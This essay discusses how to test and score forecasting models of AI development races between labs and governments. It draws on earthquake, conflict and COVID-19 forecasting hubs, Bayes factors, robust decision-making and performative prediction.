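Averaging would be easy to copy too. In the invented example with four events, the average of the racing and pacing models' forecasts would have had a mean Brier score of 0.279, better than either model's own. The Brier score of an averaged forecast is never worse than the average of the individual forecasts' scores, so a modeller should register the average as another baseline. But the hub took about two years to show that the average was more reliable than its member models, and this result doesn't show which model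 represented the epidemic correctly. Finding out whether labs respond to prizes or to danger would still require comparing the models one by one.

### Many events and few

The table compares these tests with the test of race models described earlier, which would follow five developers and two governments.

| Test | Models | Outcomes | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes in California | 19 forecasts | 31 earthquakes in five years | Five years to find a leader, ten to find its main weakness |
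| Armed conflict (second VIEWS contest) | 24 contributions | More than 2,000 country-months in a year | More than the one year of the contest, in the organisers' view |
| COVID-19 in the United States | 4 to 9 teams per round | Weekly figures for the country and its states | About two years to show that the average beat its members |
| AI races | Five families | 32 questions a year, perhaps worth only 6 independent ones | From 1.5 years to 31, depending on how much the models disagree |

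The most important difference between these fields and AI strategy is the number of repeated events. California will keep having earthquakes, and seismologists can run the same experiment in Italy and Japan. Wars and epidemics are less regular, but forecasters get new figures for many countries every month or week. AI strategy involves a few companies and two main governments, which may take only a handful of relevant actions in a year. A testing centre, sealed forecasts and good baselines would make a test of race models fairer, but they wouldn't increase the number of events.

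The way the AI race works may also change during the test. Faults in California behave much the same from one decade to the next, but an AI race is more like the pandemic, in which modelling assumptions lasted 22 weeks on average before a new variant invalidated them. If a modeller had registered forecasts in June 2026 that assumed no serious AI incident, the breach at Hugging Face in July would have invalidated that assumption.

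Seismologists have another advantage because they can learn about large earthquakes from smaller ones. Earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each additional unit of magnitude, so 31 earthquakes above magnitude 4.95 imply about three above 5.95. A model that forecasts moderate earthquakes well therefore gives some information about destructive ones. Race modellers would also have to test their models on moderate events, such as two-week pauses and reworded safeguards, but no known rule relates those events to how a lab would behave with superintelligence within reach. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, discussed in the next section, has the same problem.

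## What a score says about a race model

How far a score should change someone's confidence in a race model depends on what they believed beforehand. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, give the rule:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

In the scoring example, the evidence favoured the pacing model over the racing model by a factor of only 1.35. On Kass and Raftery's scale, a factor below 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention". The table applies the rule to factors of 1.35 and 20:

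| Probability of pacing beforehand | After a factor of 1.35 | After a factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 69% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 95% |
| 90% | 92% | 99% |

A Bayes factor of 171 is needed to raise someone's confidence in a race model from 10% to 95%. Race modellers are unlikely to reach even 20 within a few years, so they should publish the Bayes factor itself and let readers apply it to their own starting odds.

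### When a baseline beats every family

The table assumes that one of the two models is right. In the scoring example, someone who answered 50% to every question did better than both. If we add that forecaster as a third candidate and start with a third of the probability on each, then after the four events the 50% forecasts have 44%, pacing has 32% and racing has 24%. Pacing's probability falls slightly even though it scored better than racing.

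If a baseline (a past frequency or a crowd forecast) beats every family of race models over many questions, it is the better choice for forecasting that kind of event. The families' scores still rank them against each other, but ranking first doesn't confirm a family that predicted worse than the baseline.

Competition may still affect labs even if a baseline predicts their behavior better than a race model does. Labs may weaken safeguards about half the time *because* they are racing, in which case the past frequency already includes the effect. A government also can't use a past frequency to predict what would happen under a treaty that nobody has tried. It still needs a model for that, and it should trust the model's answer less if the model did worse than the baseline on ordinary events.

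A model can also score worse than a crowd and still contain information that the crowd missed. Suppose three events turn out Yes, No and Yes. The crowd's probabilities of Yes were 60%, 40% and 60%, and the model's were 90%, 20% and 30%. The crowd has the better mean Brier score, 0.160 against 0.180, but the average of the two forecasts scores 0.152. If a registered average keeps scoring better than the crowd alone, the model is adding information.

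### The case against scoring race models

Many modellers would object that race models were not built to be judged by their predictions. *Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model, such as explaining, guiding data collection or finding out which uncertainties matter most. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes but does not predict when the next one will strike. Simple models of predators and prey are wrong in detail, but "fruitfully wrong", because they show why the two populations rise and fall in cycles. On this view, the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman was worth building, even without a Brier score, because it showed how knowing a rival's progress could make a race more dangerous.

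Thompson and Derr (2009), in *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict*, reply that an explanation is only as strong as its ability to predict. Plate tectonics predicts roughly where earthquakes happen, but it explains their exact timing no better than it predicts it. The seismologists who tested models in California scored forecasts of earthquake rates, not dates. Race modellers can likewise choose a level of detail that their models support. A model might be unable to predict the month in which a lab will weaken a safeguard, but still imply that labs that have fallen behind will do so more often.

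Rubinstein (2006) takes a more radical position in *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist*. He compares economic models to fables, which draw on the real world but "are not meant to be testable". One reason is that models fail tests too easily. Rubinstein gave lecture audiences at nine universities a game in which two players each name an amount between $180 and $300. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named more then pays the other $5. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to name $180. About 13% of people did, and more than half named $300. If one such failure were enough to discard a theory, little game theory and no race models would survive.

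(The answers looked similar at all the universities, and Rubinstein found the pattern without any model. That is awkward for theorists in another way, since a past frequency would have predicted the next audience far better than the equilibrium.)

Defending a model as a fable limits its use for policy advice, and Rubinstein accepts that limit. Rubinstein is reluctant to advise governments and thinks very few models in economic theory can support serious advice. Most race modellers are less modest. Gan concludes that the White House accord will not slow the race, and Roussel and colleagues find a moratorium increasingly plausible. Modellers are free to offer fables about racing, but a claim about what six named companies will do is a prediction, and readers can reasonably ask for the model's track record.

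Supporters of robust decision-making object to basing policy on predictions at all. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends this method for futures that are hard to predict. Analysts run a model many times under different assumptions, find out where each policy fails, and look for one that does tolerably well across most of the futures. They use the method under "deep uncertainty", which RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines as when people don't know, or can't agree on, the right models, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. All three conditions apply to AI races. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) warns that seeking predictions can be "counterproductive and sometimes dangerous" for problems of this kind.

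The method grew out of an argument at RAND, an American research institute, over something very like a registered forecast. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the supporters of RAND's combat simulations to predict the coming war. The supporters declined, saying their models gave insight, not predictions, and the sceptics wondered what use such insight was. Advocates of robust decision-making later answered that the sceptics should instead have asked whether the simulations could help Britain decide which forces to send.

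For an AI example, suppose that a government must choose between a voluntary accord and binding rules with inspections, with these invented losses:

| | Labs would pace anyway | Labs would race |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | 0 | 100 |
| Binding rules | 10 | 30 |

Choosing the accord could leave the government 70 worse off than choosing binding rules, while choosing binding rules could leave it at most 10 worse off than choosing the accord. A robust planner would therefore choose binding rules without having to decide how likely the labs are to race.

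### Adjusting weights without choosing a winner

Scores fit this approach because nobody has to pick a single best model. Kass and Raftery note that analysts can turn Bayes factors into weights and use them to average the models' predictions. In the scoring example, the racing model gave a 90-day stop a 10% chance and the pacing model gave it 30%, so the average at even odds is 20%. After a factor of 1.35 in favour of pacing, the weighted forecast for a similar event is 21.5%. After a factor of 20, the racing model keeps a small weight and the forecast is 29%.

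The weights also show when a score matters to a decision. In the government's example, the accord is better on average only if the probability of pacing is above 87.5%. Exceeding that threshold from even odds takes a Bayes factor above 7. For a government that cares about average losses, a factor of 20 should therefore reverse the choice, but a factor of 1.35 should not. If the two models typically assign an event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, reaching an expected factor of 7 takes about 24 independent questions.

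This reply works less well when every model is wrong, because the weights can then concentrate on one of them for no good reason. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, re-examined a comparison of nine versions of a widely used macroeconomic model. The original data had given one version a probability of 99% and the base version 1%, though the economists who made the comparison kept using the base version. When Oelrich, Ding and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times, some version got more than 99% in 35% of the resamples, but it could be any of five versions. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) describes the same problem in research on how species are related. When the candidate models are nearly equally wrong, the method tends to favor one with high confidence and reject the others.

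More data doesn't necessarily help. In the earlier case, where every event is a coin toss and one model always forecasts 60% and the other 40%, the chance that the evidence favours one of them by a factor of more than 20 rises from about 40% after 72 questions to about 73% after 400.

Oelrich and colleagues find that such overconfidence is most likely when the models differ greatly from each other, when each is flexible in its own way, and when they underestimate how much the data vary. A test of a few rival race models could easily meet all three conditions. Choosing events on which the models disagree most, as advised earlier, therefore makes false confidence more likely, though it saves years of waiting.

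Modellers can reduce the risk by keeping the baseline among the candidates and adding versions that fall between the extremes. They can also leave out one group of related events at a time and report whether the best-scoring candidate changes. It does change in the scoring example, because without the 90-day stop the evidence favours racing.

None of this helps if the true mechanism is missing from the set. The weights always add up to 100%, even when no family describes what the labs are doing. If a government took over the leading labs for reasons that no model includes, one family would still score best. The weights would then be less useful than the robust planner's question of which policy would do least badly if all of these models are wrong.

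### From near-term events to the late stages of a race

Two models can also agree about 2027 but disagree about the last months before superintelligence, the period that matters most. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the best evidence on whether near-term accuracy carries over to such questions. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast both short-run events and risks to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

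By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares people's accuracy on these questions with their estimates of risk by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People who had forecast the near term well were not consistently more or less worried about the long term.

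Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, although both underestimated AI progress. Experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes on four AI benchmarks, and superforecasters had given 9.7%. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change or a rule that predicted trends would continue.

This result is weaker evidence against carry-over than it seems. With 169 people, a correlation has to be above about 0.15 to be statistically significant. If luck caused three quarters of the variation in accuracy over 38 questions, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. The next wave of questions resolves in 2030 and should provide better evidence.

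The tournament tested people, and someone can be good at forecasting the cost of hydrogen for reasons unrelated to their views on extinction. But a formal model uses the same equations for its near-term and late-stage predictions. If Gan's model keeps correctly predicting how labs respond to a growing prize, that is some reason to believe what it implies about a larger prize.

But a model can be right in both periods and still leave us unable to forecast the second. In the two-country game described at the start, accelerating is the only equilibrium in the first period, when a disaster costs 1. If AI becomes more dangerous and the cost rises to 3 in the second period, mutual care becomes an equilibrium as well. The model would score very well for predicting racing in the first period, but that score would not help us predict which equilibrium the countries will choose in the second. If the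 winner's payoff also rose, from 10 to more than 14, accelerating would again be the only equilibrium. So a forecaster would need to know how fast the prize and the danger grow relative to each other, and near-term events may not reveal that.

Labs may also change how secretive they are. If they hide their strongest systems for longer, joint restraint becomes harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and outsiders would see fewer of the events they could use to check whether the model still works.

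The actors may be different people with different aims. An evolutionary model can reasonably describe a company that copies profitable rivals, but a defence ministry that has taken control of the company's data centres might not copy anyone. The US government has already intervened once, by suspending foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026.

A reader can allow for these changes with a rough discount. Suppose that near-term tests have raised a model from 50% to 95%, and that there is an even chance that the late stage works in the same way. If it doesn't, the tests are irrelevant and the model goes back to 50%. The model's probability for the late stage is then

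0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% ≈ 73%.

The near-term factor of 20 has shrunk to about 2.6. Even unlimited near-term evidence could not raise the model above 75%, a factor of 3.

Modellers can improve on an even chance by checking whether their scores hold up as the stakes rise. Labs will be more valuable in 2029 than in 2027, and their systems more dangerous. If a model scores as well in 2029 as it did in 2027, extending it further is a little safer. If its errors grow each year, readers have reason to discount its predictions more heavily.

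### Forecasts that change what they predict

Labs and governments can read forecasts about themselves and react to them. If a respected group published a 60% chance that one signatory would break the White House accord, the others might break it first, or the government might send in auditors and prevent the breach. Either way, the outcome would no longer be a clean test of the model.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a forecast a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after the forecaster makes it. In one example, a newspaper predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, so an honest forecaster could defend any of them. Similarly, if firms in the mixed region of Fudenberg and Koh's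 model can end up either racing or pacing, a widely trusted forecast might influence which they do.

Even a proper scoring rule can reward a false report when the published forecast affects the outcome. Suppose that the true chance of defection is 10% plus 0.6 times the published probability. The only fixed point, where the published probability equals the true chance, is 25%, with an expected Brier score of about 0.19. A forecaster who publishes 0% reduces the true chance to 10% and expects a better score of 0.10. The log score also rewards a false report. The best report under that rule is about 5%, which makes the true chance 13%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under fairly mild conditions the score-maximising forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it is exactly 0% or 100%. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also shows that proper rules can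 reward experts for manipulating the world, and proposes a simple class of rules that avoids this.

The distortion is small when few people act on the forecast. If each extra percentage point published raised the true chance by only 0.05 points, and 25% were still the fixed point, the best report under the Brier score would be 23.6%, against a true chance of 24.9%. Most forecasts from race models probably have even less influence now, but the distortion would grow if governments began to rely on them.

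Sometimes no published forecast can be right, because publishing it changes the outcome. Suppose that a government sends inspectors whenever the published chance of defection is above 50%, and that a lab will defect if and only if no inspectors come. A forecast of 80% prevents the defection, and a forecast of 30% allows it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes the same problem for forecasts of Covid-19 cases, which can prompt measures that prevent those cases. Its solution is to forecast the outcome for each possible response. In the example, a forecast of 100% without inspectors and 0% with them is correct whatever the government does.

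Conditioning a forecast on the response to it, such as inspections, works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through that response. If a rival lab also reads the forecast and speeds up, conditioning on inspections isn't enough. Boeken and colleagues also prove that ordinary proper scores can still fail for conditional forecasts, because the forecaster can influence which condition occurs.

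A modeller who mainly wants a fair test can keep the number away from the people it concerns:

| Arrangement | Can labs react to the number? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed publication: the forecast appears after the deadline | No | Nobody knows how many failed forecasts stayed private |
| Sealed deposit: a public notice lists the questions, and the probabilities stay locked until the deadline | No, though they know that a forecast exists | The code must stay locked too, or others could run it |
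| Forecasts conditional on publication: one probability if published and another if not | Yes, when it is published | The published number can still be slanted or self-fulfilling |

A sealed deposit is usually the best choice for testing. The modeller can leave the prediction file with an independent testing centre or publish the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The file should include a long random number. Otherwise, a reader who knew the wording could work out the predicted percentage by computing the fingerprint for each whole percentage from 0 to 100 and finding the one that matches.

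For forecasts conditional on publication, the modeller should toss a coin to decide which questions to publish. This prevents anyone from choosing the convenient ones and lets the modeller measure the effect of publishing. But with 20 published and 20 unpublished questions, a difference of less than about 30 percentage points in how often the events happen would be hard to tell from luck.

Keeping a race model's probabilities unpublished doesn't remove the model's influence if the model itself is already public. Rubinstein asked students how many of 196 workers a company with falling profits should keep. When a table listed the profit for each option, 16% of mathematics students chose the most profitable one. When a formula replaced the table, about 75% did. An official who has studied a race model in which speed is the solution to an equation may likewise become more inclined to race.

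Secrecy also does harm when the forecast is a warning. A modeller who believes that a lab is 60% likely to abandon an agreement, and that this would carry a serious risk of disaster, should tell the people who could prevent it. The modeller can then record the warning and stop using that question to test the model.
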